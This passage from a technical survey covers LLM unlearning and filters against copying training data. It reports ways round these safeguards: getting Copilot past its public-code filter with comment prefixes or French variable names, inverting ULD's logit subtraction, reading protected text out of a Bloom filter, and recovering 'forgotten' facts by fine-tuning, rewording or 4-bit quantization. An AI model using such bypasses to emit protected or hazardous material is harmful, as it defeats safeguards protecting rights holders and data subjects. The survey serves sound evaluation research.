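Ippolito and colleagues tested this by giving models from the open GPT-Neo family 50 tokens from the Pile and having them write the next 50. Where the models would otherwise have copied the original text, MemFree made the continuations much less similar to it. But some were still close enough that a reader would call them copies. The models misspelled a word, changed the spacing or wrote "&" for "and", then continued the passage. This can happen without any intent to evade the filter, because when the system blocks the most likely token, the next most likely is often a variant of it.

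Near copies are common even without a filter. When the researchers also counted continuations that scored above 0.75 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, the number of memorised passages rose by as much as a factor of two. They chose the threshold by looking at examples and warn that it may count some passages that a person wouldn't consider memorised.

GitHub, the software-hosting company, offers a filter of this kind in Copilot, its coding assistant. Users can turn on a setting to "block suggestions matching public code", which in 2022 blocked matches of about 150 characters. Ippolito and colleagues tried to get past it with a famous function from the video game *Quake* that computes inverse square roots. Copilot stopped when they typed the function's opening lines, but it wrote out the whole function as comments when they put Python's comment symbol in front of each line. When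 they used French variable names, it wrote the function with French names. Copilot also got past the filter on ordinary prompts by changing capitals or spacing. The researchers sent their findings to GitHub and OpenAI before submitting the paper, so the current filter may behave differently.

### Certified limits on copying

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, which also uses a Bloom filter but has a model rewrite the copied passages instead of blocking single tokens.

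1. The model writes a complete reply.
2. The system ignores differences in case, spacing and punctuation, and looks up every run of 25 characters. It joins overlapping matches into longer quotations.
3. If any quotation reaches the limit, for example 50 characters, a second model receives the list of quotations and rewrites the reply to avoid them.
4. The system repeats the check and the rewriting a fixed number of times. If a long quotation still remains, it refuses to answer.

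The last step certifies the filter. The Bloom filter has no false negatives, so no quotation over the limit can reach the user.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on versions of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned on news articles, giving the model the first 200 tokens of each article to continue. This table shows the longest stretch, in characters, that any reply shared with the real continuation:

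| Method | *New York Times* articles | CNN and *Daily Mail* articles |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 |
| System prompt against copying | 542 | 575 |
| MemFree | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |
| BloomScrub with refusals | 41 | 42 |

Without refusals, 10.9% of BloomScrub's replies on the *Times* articles still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters from somewhere in the collection. With refusals, none did, so the system must have refused at least that share of requests. That is a high refusal rate, but the test was severe, since an ordinary user seldom pastes in the start of an article that the model has memorised. Many of the remaining quotations contained long names, such as "The Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which is over 50 characters by itself.

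Rewritten text also reads better than text produced by blocking. In one weather report, MemFree's only visible changes to a copied sentence were a missing "ed" and an extra space. BloomScrub hardly affected the model's answers to factual questions about the articles. This suits copyright better than forgetting would, because facts are generally free to use. But the certificate covers only literal quotation. A reply that joined several 45-character quotations with new words would pass, and Zhang and colleagues leave close paraphrase as an open problem.

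Another family of methods limits copying without a list of protected texts, by comparing the model with a "safe" one that never saw them. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) describes CP-k, which Vyas and colleagues proposed in 2023. The system draws a reply y from the ordinary model, which gives it probability p(y), and looks up the probability q(y) that the safe model gives it. It rejects the reply if log(p(y)/q(y)) is greater than k. If the system accepts a share a of all replies, the chance that it produces any particular one is therefore at most

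e^k · q(y) / a.

With k at 5 and half of all replies accepted, this is about 300 times the safe model's own probability. If the safe model would write a page of a novel once in 10³⁰ attempts, the page is still very unlikely at 300 times that probability. The same is true of close paraphrases, since the safe model is unlikely to paraphrase a book it never saw. But the difference between the models adds up over a long reply, so a fixed k will also reject long replies that copy nothing.

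*Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* introduces a variant that uses an unlearned version of the model as the reference and penalises the tokens that caused each rejection, so it finds an acceptable reply in a few attempts. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) likewise uses a safe model to bound a risky one, and includes a proof that this reduces the risk of copying. These guarantees depend on the reference model. If the safe model's training data included a copy of the novel, q(y) is no longer tiny and the bound gives little protection.

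### Offset unlearning

Changing the logits lets the system lower the probability of a forgotten answer without a list of forbidden sequences. An early method called DExperts, which Qiu and colleagues describe, combined a model's predictions with those of an "expert" and an "anti-expert" to steer it away from unwanted text. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, apply the idea to unlearning. They take two copies of a small model, train one to forget, and add the difference between them to the logits of the large model:

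l_new = l_large + α (l_tuned − l_untuned).

The number α sets the strength of the adjustment. Both copies start out identical, so the difference between them is zero at first. Training leaves the large model and one copy unchanged, and adjusts the other copy until the combined output shows the desired forgetting.

The formula multiplies the large model's probability for each token by (p_tuned / p_untuned)^α and then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose training lowers the small model's probability for a forgotten name from 80% to 8%, and the large model gives the name 90%. If the small model's probabilities for all other tokens rise in proportion, the name's combined probability is about 16% with α at 1. With α at 0.2, it is about 81%, and the name is still by far the most likely token.

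Huang and colleagues saw the same pattern on TOFU, where one of the invented authors, Hina Ameen, writes about geology. With α at 0.2, the system gave the answer it was meant to forget word for word. At 0.5 it gave the answer in slightly different words, at 1 it said she writes mythology, and at 5 it produced gibberish.

Their main test used Llama 2 13B as the large model and two copies of Llama 2 7B as the small ones, with ten authors to forget. They adjusted each method until its answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the right ones about as much as a retrained model's did, then compared the damage elsewhere. These are the overlap scores with gradient ascent as the training method:

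| Model | Forgotten authors | Retained authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 96.3 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Retrained | 38.9 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 85.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the large model | 38.8 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 80.2 |
| Offset unlearning | 38.6 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 82.1 |

Offset unlearning preserved knowledge of real authors much better than changing the large model's weights, but it damaged knowledge of the retained invented authors even more. Neither method came close to matching the retrained model. Training the small model to give evasive answers instead preserved more, with an overlap of 72.4 on the retained authors. But the system still gave the answers it was meant to forget an average probability of 91.5%, down from 98.3%, so anyone who could see the logits could easily find them.

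### ULD: subtracting a model that remembers

*Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* turns the training goal around. Its method, ULD (Unlearning from Logit Difference), trains an assistant model to remember the forget set and to know nothing else, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's:

l_new = l_original − α · l_assistant.

The assistant is trained to minimise the ordinary training loss on the forget set plus a second loss on retained text, which is lowest when the assistant gives every token the same probability. Neither loss keeps falling as the assistant moves further from a target, unlike the objective in gradient ascent. On a retained question, the assistant's logits should be about equal, and subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities.

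Suppose there are three possible next tokens, the first of which is the forgotten answer, and α is 1.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Original probabilities | 94% | 5% | 2% |
| Assistant's logits | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| New logits | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| New probabilities | 21% | 58% | 21% |

The probability of the forgotten answer falls from 94% to 21%, and the second token becomes the most likely. With α at 0.75, the value used in the TOFU experiments, the first two tokens would tie at 42%. The formula doesn't guarantee that the result matches a retrained model. The match depends on how well the assistant model has learned the forget set and on the choice of α.

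Adding the assistant's logits back gives 5, 2 and 1 again. Anyone who has the assistant, knows α and can see the system's output probabilities can therefore recover the original distribution exactly, without direct access to the original model. The ULD experiments also applied a filter to prevent errors from the subtraction, so there the recovery is exact only for tokens that pass the filter.

As a way of changing outputs, ULD works well. These are its TOFU results with Llama 2 7B:

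| Authors to forget | Forget quality | Model utility | Overlap on retained authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.62 | 98.2 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 98.3 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 93.4 |
| 20 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 85.9 |

The utility score supports the paper's claim of no loss, but the last column shows that the model's answers about retained authors got worse as the forget set grew. The same paper also reran offset unlearning, which did far worse, with a forget quality of at most 0.0001 for ten authors. No official code was available, so the paper, which proposes a rival method, used its own implementation.

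The assistant needs varied training data. With only the original questions and answers, forget quality for twenty authors was about 10⁻⁷, presumably because it had learned the exact wording and had little to subtract when the wording changed. Adding two GPT-3.5 paraphrases of each raised forget quality to about 0.5. Training the assistant to be uncertain about false versions of the same answers raised the overlap on retained authors from 72.3 to 86.4.

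In a second test, on a Mistral 7B model fine-tuned on passages from a Harry Potter book, ULD lowered the overlap between the model's continuations and the book from 17.0 to 4.6. The model had scored 9.0 before fine-tuning, so ULD lowered the overlap too far, as many of the adapters did. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks barely changed.

### Extra computation and shared vocabularies

Unlike changing the weights, adjusting the logits requires extra computation for every token. Offset unlearning runs three models. With one 13-billion-parameter model and two 7-billion-parameter models, each token takes about twice as much computation as with the 13-billion-parameter model alone. If the large model had 70 billion parameters instead, the increase would be only about 20%. ULD builds its assistant from the first 8 of Llama's 32 layers and adds a LoRA, so it needs roughly a quarter more computation.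 Running the models in parallel can avoid the added delay but doesn't reduce the total computation.

The models must also share a vocabulary, because the formulas combine logits token by token. If one model treats "Hogwarts" as a single token and the other splits it into "Hog" and "warts", the first model's score for "Hogwarts" has no matching score in the second. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by using models from one family. ULD avoids it by building the assistant from part of the original model, which requires access to that model's weights. One version of *Anchored Decoding* compares the models byte by byte, so it works when their vocabularies differ.

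Huang and colleagues present their method as a way to unlearn in "black-box" models, whose weights are inaccessible. It works without the weights but needs the logit of every token, and they acknowledge that companies such as OpenAI have begun to restrict access to logits. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) also lists access to the logits as a requirement, though it notes that these methods can be added to a system already in use. In practice, such methods suit the company that runs the model better than its customers.

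Newer methods try to fix specific weaknesses. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) trains two small models to stand in for the existing model and the ideal retrained one, and uses the difference between them to steer the large model. It also trains the steered behaviour into the large model's weights, which removes the extra computation per token. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) addresses the damage to closely related knowledge seen in ULD's results. It trains a deletion assistant on the forget set together with similar retained facts, and a compensation assistant on the similar facts alone, which is meant to offset the deletion assistant's damage to those facts.

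### GUARD: restricting generation token by token

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, combine a prompt classifier with a filter that changes from question to question.

1. A small classifier reads an average of a language model's internal vectors for the prompt and decides whether the prompt concerns forgotten material. If not, the model answers as usual.
2. If it does, a text encoder called SBERT finds the most similar answer in the stored forget set. GPT-4o-mini picks out the phrases in that answer that the model must not reveal.
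3. The model writes its reply by beam search, which extends several candidate texts in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. The system drops any candidate that starts to spell out a forbidden phrase, or whose latest word is too similar in meaning to a forbidden one. Less similar words get a smaller penalty.

For example, if the forbidden phrase is "historical fiction", the system drops a candidate as soon as it ends in "historical". The similarity check may also rule out "history". The model then continues with its next choice, perhaps "romance", and gives a fluent wrong answer, as a retrained model might. An ordinary output filter would replace the whole reply with a refusal.

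On TOFU's two-author task, GUARD reached a forget quality of 0.16 with Llama 2 7B, compared with 0.05 for the best alternative that Deng and colleagues tested, and model utility did not change. The overlap with the forgotten answers was 0.39, close to the retrained model's 0.41. Without the similarity check, forget quality fell to 0.003. Forbidding every word of the stored answer gave the same forget quality as forbidding only the chosen phrases, even though the overlap dropped to 0.02 and the replies no longer resembled the retrained model's. Forget quality can be the same despite such a large difference because the task has only 40 questions, so the score changes in coarse steps.

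On MUSE-News, a benchmark built from BBC articles, GUARD suppressed more than it should have:

| Measure | Original model | Retrained model | GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing forgotten articles | 58.4 | 20.8 | 4.3 |
| Answering questions about them | 63.9 | 33.1 | 4.9 |
| Answering questions about retained articles | 55.2 | 55.0 | 55.2 |
| Privacy leakage (ideally 0) | −99.8 | 0 | 109.6 |

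The privacy score is based on a membership inference test. A score far from zero in either direction suggests that someone could tell the forgotten articles from ones the model never saw. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but caution that the test is unreliable here, partly because the two sets of articles differ in date.

GUARD also needs both its classifier and its retrieval step to succeed. With two authors to forget, the classifier missed 2.6% of reworded questions, and SBERT picked the wrong stored answer for 5.4%. If the errors are independent, about 8% of reworded questions got either no restriction or the wrong one. A second, slower encoder halved the retrieval errors.

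### What the filter has to know

To find the forbidden phrases, GUARD has to keep the answers it is meant to forget and search them for every flagged question. Bogen and colleagues argue that this is a general problem. An output filter that blocks Spiderman must be able to recognise him, probably because someone trained it on pictures of him. Even if a developer removed every trace of the character from the model, the system around the model would still contain information about him.

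How much it contains depends on the method:

| Method | What the operator keeps | What someone who obtains it could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | The forbidden words | The words themselves |
| Classifier | Weights trained on forbidden examples | Whether a given text resembles them |
| Bloom filter | Bits set by the protected text | Whether a given sequence is in it |
| Offset unlearning | A tuned and an untuned small model | Which answers the tuning made less likely |
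| ULD | An assistant trained on the forget set | The forget set, by asking the assistant |
| GUARD | The forgotten answers | Everything in them |

A Bloom filter can reveal the texts it was built from, although it looks the safest of these. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that BloomScrub doesn't need the protected texts once the filter exists. But if the filter stores 25-character sequences, someone who knows 24 consecutive characters of a stored article could recover the rest by trying each of the forty or so possible next characters, seeing which one gives a match, then moving along by one and repeating. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a wrong character would match only about once in 25 steps, and anyone who followed it would soon reach a point where no next character matches.

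Whether this matters depends on the reason for forgetting. A newspaper that objects to a chatbot reprinting its articles may not mind if the operator keeps a list of them to block. A person who has asked a company to erase a home address has more reason to object to any record of it. ULD is the most awkward case because the operator has to train a new model to remember the material that someone asked to have removed.

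## Why memorised content stays in the weights behind a guardrail

Prompts and filters don't change a model's weights, yet they often score about as well as fine-tuning on the standard benchmarks. Either guardrails make a model forget, or the benchmarks measure something other than forgetting. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues raised this question in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, which tested deliberately simple guardrails on Who's Harry Potter, TOFU and WMDP.

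### Simple guardrails on three benchmarks

For Harry Potter, researchers put an instruction before each of the 300 prompts that Eldan and Russinovich had used, telling the model to answer as if it had never known about the books. This roughly halved the familiarity score of the Llama 2 7B chat model, though 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered it more. Larger models followed the instruction better. Llama 2 13B with the prompt did better than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 did better than every Llama 2 model, fine-tuned or not, by refusing to answer questions about Harry Potter. These results show that a capable model needs only a few sentences of instruction to pass this test, but they don't show that prompting beats fine-tuning, because the models compared differ in size.

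The instruction also affected the 7B model's answers to unrelated questions:

| Model | HellaSwag | ARC-easy | ARC-challenge | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7% | 74.4% | 44.0% | 33.8% |
| Fine-tuned to forget | 55.7% | 72.4% | 41.4% | 32.8% |
| Prompted to forget | 18.9% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 33.6% |

In HellaSwag, a model picks which of four endings best continues a short description, so guessing would score 25%. The prompted model scored below that on questions unrelated to Harry Potter.

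On TOFU, a one-line prompt didn't change the replies at all, so Thaker, Maurya and colleagues put filters on the output. One asked a language model whether the reply contained information about any of the listed authors. Another was a classifier built on Llama 2, and the simplest searched for the authors' names. Each cell gives the share of forgotten questions on which the system withheld the answer, followed by the share of retained questions it answered correctly.

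| Filter | 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 95.0%, 99.8% | 97.5%, 99.6% | 92.2%, 99.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained | 82.5%, 75.3% | 99.5%, 9.9% | 92.5%, 21.2% |
| Llama 2 7B, trained classifier | 97%, 99% | 99%, 99% | 97%, 93% |
| Name search | 100%, 100% | 94%, 100% | 92%, 100% |

Eleven of the twelve set-ups caught between 92% and 100% of the forgotten questions. The untrained Llama filter was the exception, and it blocked nearly everything when its list had ten names. Training a classifier solved this at little cost, which matters to organisations such as hospitals that may not be able to send their records to GPT-4 for checking.

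These filters would fail TOFU's statistical test, because a retrained model answers the questions wrongly while a filtered system refuses to answer. Thaker, Maurya and colleagues reply that a user never has a retrained model to compare with. The name search also breaks the truth ratio, because most of the reworded right answers contain an author's name. The filtered system gives those answers a probability of zero, so the ratio divides by zero.

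WMDP's answers are single letters, which give an output filter nothing to read. The researchers used a prompt telling the model to answer incorrectly if the question could help someone create a weapon, and also the input filter that Pan and Wang later took as their baseline. The table compares these with two methods that change the weights:

| Method | Biology | Cybersecurity | Chemistry | MMLU |
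|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% |
| Prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% |
| Input filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% |
| SSD (changes weights) | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% |
| RMU (changes weights) | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% |

The filter roughly matched SSD, which weakens the weights most tied to the forget set, at unlearning and did far less damage to general knowledge. RMU was well ahead of the filter on biology and cybersecurity but had no effect on chemistry. It also cut accuracy on MMLU's ordinary virology questions from 52.4% to 25.9%, compared with 48.2% under the filter.

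### Why the scores cannot separate the two

All three benchmarks score a model on its outputs or on the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs. A guardrail controls both, so a model can score well whatever its weights contain. *K-Bench* (2026) makes the related criticism that the main benchmarks check one output channel and count it as a success when that channel stops leaking.

*The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) describes how evaluations of unlearning often leave out a comparison with a retrained model. TOFU includes this comparison, but several later papers use its questions and drop it. MUSE uses its retrained model to score privacy leakage, but when testing whether a model can reproduce or answer questions about forgotten articles, researchers treat a lower score as better without checking what the retrained model would score. RWKU has no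 retrained model, and WMDP measures whether an ability has dropped, without reference to particular training data.

Unless scores are compared with those of a model retrained without the forgotten articles, a system that refuses every request gets the best possible score. In Deng and colleagues' tests on MUSE-News, the retrained model scored 20.8 for reproducing those articles, because some overlap arises by chance. A system that always refuses would score about zero and look better than a model that never saw the articles. Yoon and colleagues point out that this rewards the methods that block replies most reliably, and that researchers then tune new methods to do the same.

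They also describe a case that no list of forbidden questions would cover. Suppose a developer trains a model without permission on worked solutions to mathematics problems and later has to make it unlearn them. A filter can block every problem in the dataset, but the model may have learned a general skill from the solutions and still use it on other problems. Whether it should keep that skill depends on whether a model retrained without the solutions would have it.

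Thaker, Maurya and colleagues don't claim that guardrails remove anything. They call for metrics that distinguish guardrails from fine-tuning, such as measures based on direct inspection of the weights. Their own experiments assume a user who can only send queries and doesn't try to trick the system. The scores are a fair measure in that setting because the user sees only the output.

They defend the assumption with an argument about privacy. If a developer released a model's weights before unlearning, nobody can recall the old copies, so unlearning protects private data only when the weights have stayed secret. That is right about models already released, but it doesn't cover a developer who wants to unlearn before release, or insiders with access to a secret model.

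### The same weights before and after

The case against guardrails can be put exactly, using a definition of removal from Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Take a question whose answer nobody could guess from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Write Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the information if and only if

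I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In other words, if the true answer had been 1949 instead, the weights after unlearning would not be predictably different.

A guardrail leaves the weights unchanged, so U(θ) = θ and I(U(θ); Y) = I(θ; Y). If the weights determined the date before the guardrail, they held one bit of information about it, and they still do. Any procedure that could recover the date from the weights then will still recover it with the guardrail in place.

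The argument also applies to the adapters, gates and logit adjustments in the earlier sections, wherever the original model had learned the material and its weights stay frozen. It doesn't apply where the material was never in the remaining weights, as with a deleted module or, approximately, a model trained to look facts up. Ren and colleagues write that removal "inevitably requires modifying the model parameters".

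How much this matters depends on who can run the model without its guardrail. The developer's own staff can, since they need the bare model for testing and for training new versions. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, Roger mentions misuse by insiders as a problem that checks on outside users' accounts would not solve. Staff can also expose the material by accident if they fine-tune the same weights for a new product and nobody reinstalls the guardrail.

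When one company adds a filter to its product, other companies building on the same model don't get that filter. Only the provider can put a guardrail in front of every product, and that guardrail has to cover every way of reaching the model.

Anyone who receives released weights can run the model without the guardrail. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) notes that separate models which screen inputs and outputs remain useful in a running service but can't stop someone with the weights from changing the model. Someone who steals the weights can likewise modify the model or run it without the filter.

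Outsiders can sometimes extract memorised text without any of this access. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found that four commercial models could still yield long passages of copyrighted books despite their safeguards.

### The answer in the middle layers

An output filter clearly leaves the answer in the system, because the model generates it before the filter discards it. This is less obvious with a prompt, because a model that follows an instruction to forget might never compute the answer.

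Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues examined the internals of such a model in *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*. They first fine-tuned the model to recognise the markers described earlier and to reply "forgot" when the answer appears between them, so their method is not a plain guardrail. After fine-tuning, however, the weights stay fixed, and whether the model answers depends only on the prompt.

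They used the logit lens. A language model normally turns a vector into token probabilities only after its last layer. The logit lens applies that final step to vectors from earlier layers, which gives a rough idea of what the model would output if it stopped there. When they marked "Paris" and asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was still the leading token in the middle layers, and "Forgot" replaced it only at the last layer. When they marked "Japan" instead, the model still output "Paris". They conclude that language models "pretend to forget".

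Their summary figures are harder to interpret. An "internal answer score" reflects how often the right answer is the top token across the layers. For Llama 2 7B trained with LoRA, it was 0.03 on questions like those in training and 0.14 on questions of a different kind. When they trained only the last layer, it was zero on both. They attribute this to more aggressive forgetting, but training only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so it can't have erased an answer there. The zero more likely reflects the limits of the logit lens, which can miss information present in another form.

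*TULIP* (2026) reports a more direct experiment with two models, one fine-tuned on a set of facts and one that never saw them. The researchers ask both the same question, copy a single middle-layer vector from the first model into the second, and let the second finish its computation. The second model then produces the answer. Its own later layers could not have supplied the fact, so the copied vector must have contained it. This shows that the fine-tuned model, before any unlearning, has already worked out the answer by its middle layers. A method that acts only on the last layers or the output therefore intervenes after that point.

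### Weight changes that only silence the output

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues raise the good objection that fine-tuning is brittle too, and that nobody has conclusively shown that it makes forgotten data harder to recover than a prompt or filter does. Content can't be removed from a model without changing its weights, but fine-tuning may change the wrong ones.

In *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026), unlearning applied to layer 30, near the end of the model, changed weights but did not remove the stored knowledge. The probability of the right English answers inside the model went from 29.39% to 29.42%, and the German figure was just as stable. Unlearning at layer 2 removed too much. The model's internal recall in Hindi of material it was supposed to keep fell from 30.05% to 3.47%. Layers 9 and 16 worked better.

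Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Do LLMs Really Forget?* that a model's output can reveal nothing about a fact that its internal representation still contains. A model's last step multiplies a vector R by a matrix to get the logits. Suppose one number in R is positive if the WHO's founding year is 1948 and negative if it is 1949, and the matrix adds this number equally to every token's logit. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the output reveals nothing about the year, but anyone who can read R can tell which it is.

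In the general case, let S be the sensitive content, C the text so far and Z the next token. Let μ be the average signal that S produces along some direction in R, and τ² the variance of the noise along that direction. The number ε measures how unequally the direction affects the logits. Under some assumptions about the noise,

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² Var(μ), and

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ)/τ²),

where N(μ), the entropy power, measures how spread out the signal is. Training can bring ε to zero, and with it the information in the output, without touching the second bound. If N(μ) is three times τ², the vector still carries at least one bit. The theorem shows that this can happen. Whether real methods do it is a matter for experiment.

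To test whether models still hold content after unlearning, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained a small new output layer, called a probe, on each layer of the unlearned models. Each probe was trained on part of the forget set and tested on the rest. One question asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After unlearning with NPO, Llama 2 7B answered 2004, but the probe on layer 28 gave the right year, 2005. A probe can guess some answers from related ones, so one example is weak evidence, but the researchers found substantial leaks on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP.

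RMU looks robust to linear probes that choose among a few options, but leaks heavily to probes that can generate free-form answers. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) also warns that suppressing the output can leave the target knowledge readable in earlier layers. Its own method concentrates edits at about 60% of the model's depth.

### Deeb and Roger's test

Probes read the vectors a model computes for a particular question, so they may miss knowledge that is in the weights but no longer retrieved. Deeb and Roger designed a test for such knowledge.

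1. The researchers choose a set of facts that the model knows and that are independent of each other, so that learning some gives no help in guessing the rest.
2. They apply an unlearning method to all of them.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four-fifths of the facts, or 628 multiple-choice questions.
4. They test it on the remaining 157.

Fine-tuning can teach the model to try answering such questions again, but it can't teach the model the facts in the last group. If the model gets those facts right, they must have been in its weights all along.

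Most of the experiments used Llama 3 8B. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, and WMDP questions with the overlapping ones taken out. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on a retain set, and training on wrong answers. The researchers set the strength of each so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%. They then computed

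recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model ÷ accuracy of the original model,

with both measured on the held-out questions after the same fine-tuning. For facts from pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%.

The recovery rate doesn't correct for guessing, so it slightly overstates how much knowledge came back. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean about 62% for the unlearned model. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so the model would still have recovered about four-fifths of what it knew beyond that. Stronger unlearning didn't help much. In one run with RMU, the researchers applied unlearning so strongly that accuracy on retained material dropped to 25%, and the model still recovered the forgotten years.

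A guardrail would be worse at preventing recovery than any of these methods. It leaves the weights unchanged, so someone who has them starts from the original model, and the recovery rate is 100% by definition.

Facts the model had learned recently gave a different result. The researchers fine-tuned it on invented people's birth years and then tried to remove them. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but for the other two methods it was below 35%, which can't be far above guessing if the original model knew nearly all the dates. This is the best sign in the study that changing weights can remove something. It also supports the earlier doubt about TOFU, whose facts come from the same kind of brief fine-tuning. (Roger's post says that no technique came close to halving accuracy after retraining on any of the datasets, which doesn't fit the paper's figure for the birthdays.)

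The low recovery on birthdays might also have meant that the test can't detect well-hidden facts, so Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, then ran unlearning on only the second half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forgotten birthdays but stayed at 82% on others from the same list. Fine-tuning on some of the forgotten birthdays then raised accuracy on the rest of them to 83%. The test can therefore detect facts hidden person by person, at least in this artificial case.

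One reader of Roger's post objected that the test may be too strict. Even if everything about Harry Potter were perfectly removed, the gap left behind might reveal enough that a little new training could recover the rest. Roger replied that if fine-tuning can easily recover the facts from the gap, an attacker could do the same. That seems right if the concern is misuse. The objection also has less force for birth years chosen at random, because they can't be inferred from other knowledge.

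The test's designers acknowledge two limits. If a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, training on some facts might not bring back the others, and the model would pass with all of them still in its weights. The test also needs independent facts, so it can't show whether a skill such as programming is gone. Roger sums up the methods they tried as "much closer to refusal training than to information removal".

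Doshi and Stickland (2024) reached a similar conclusion with simpler methods in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*. They tested the unlearning methods RMU and LLMU on biology questions. Rewording the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, raised accuracy more than tenfold in some cases. Training on unrelated data restored almost all of the original performance, and the model can't have relearned the forgotten biology from data that didn't contain it.

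### Knowledge that returns when weights are rounded

Forgotten material can even come back without further training. Developers often quantise a model, storing each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) quantised models that had been unlearned with some protection for the knowledge they were meant to keep. On average, the models showed 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost before being quantised to 4 bits, and 83% afterwards. One model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books went from 13% to about 89%. Quantising to 8 bits did not have this effect.

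Rounding the weights adds no information about the forget set, so the content that came back was still in the weights after unlearning. Rounding also takes no skill, and a user who does it to fit a downloaded model on a laptop could recover the content by accident.

The usual formula for rounding a weight w to N bits is

Q(w) = Δ · Round(w/Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1),

where the maximum is over a group of weights. If the largest weight in the group is 0.2, the step Δ is 0.025 for 4 bits and about 0.0016 for 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.030 to 0.034. At 4 bits, both values round to 0.025, and the change disappears. At 8 bits, they round to about 0.030 and 0.034, and it survives. Zhang and colleagues argue that this happens across the whole model, because unlearning uses very small learning rates to protect other knowledge. A typical rate is 0.00001, while Meta trained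 Llama 3 8B with a peak rate thirty times as high. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation.

This explanation must be incomplete, though, because small changes to a great many weights should mostly survive rounding. When a weight moves from 0.036 to 0.040, it crosses a rounding boundary, and its rounded value jumps from 0.025 to 0.050. If weights are spread evenly, a change of 0.004 takes 16% of them across such a boundary, and the rounded value of each of those moves by 0.025. The average change is therefore 0.004, the same as before rounding.

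In *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization*, Yuan and Yuan (2026) trace much of the effect to a defect in the training code. Many unlearning programs store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose values are further apart for larger numbers. Around 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart. A training step of 0.00001 is less than half that gap, so the program rounds the weight back to its old value at every step. Around 0.001, the values are close enough together that the same step changes the weight. Training therefore moves only the weights nearest zero, and some 4-bit formats round those same weights to zero or to a few values beside it.

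Five of the seven public codebases that Yuan and Yuan audited had this defect when run on a single processor, including the one used for the 2024 results. In that codebase and in OpenUnlearning, a widely used toolkit, between 83% and 95% of the weights never changed. In a program for WMDP, at most 22% of the trained weights stayed the same. OpenUnlearning switches to a more precise format when it runs on several processors, so researchers with more hardware might never notice the problem.

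The remedy is to round at random. With values 0.00012 apart, a step of 0.00001 has about an 8% chance of moving the weight to the next value, which gives the right change on average. On MUSE-News with Llama 2 7B, this cut the score for reproducing forgotten articles after 4-bit rounding from 30.2 to 0.09. That comparison overstates the benefit, because those models had unlearned too much and their privacy scores were far from zero. When Yuan and Yuan stopped training earlier, 4-bit rounding raised the score by 24.9 points with the defect and 2.1 without it. Some common 4-bit schemes, which round weights in groups of 128, brought back very little even with the defect.

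The return of text after rounding is less general than it looked in 2024, but the corrected models may still hold the information. The defective models had stopped reciting the forgotten articles, yet they had never forgotten the facts very well. Their score for answering questions about the articles was 49.4 before rounding and 48.4 after. In Deng and colleagues' tests on the same benchmark, the original model scored 63.9 and the retrained one 33.1.

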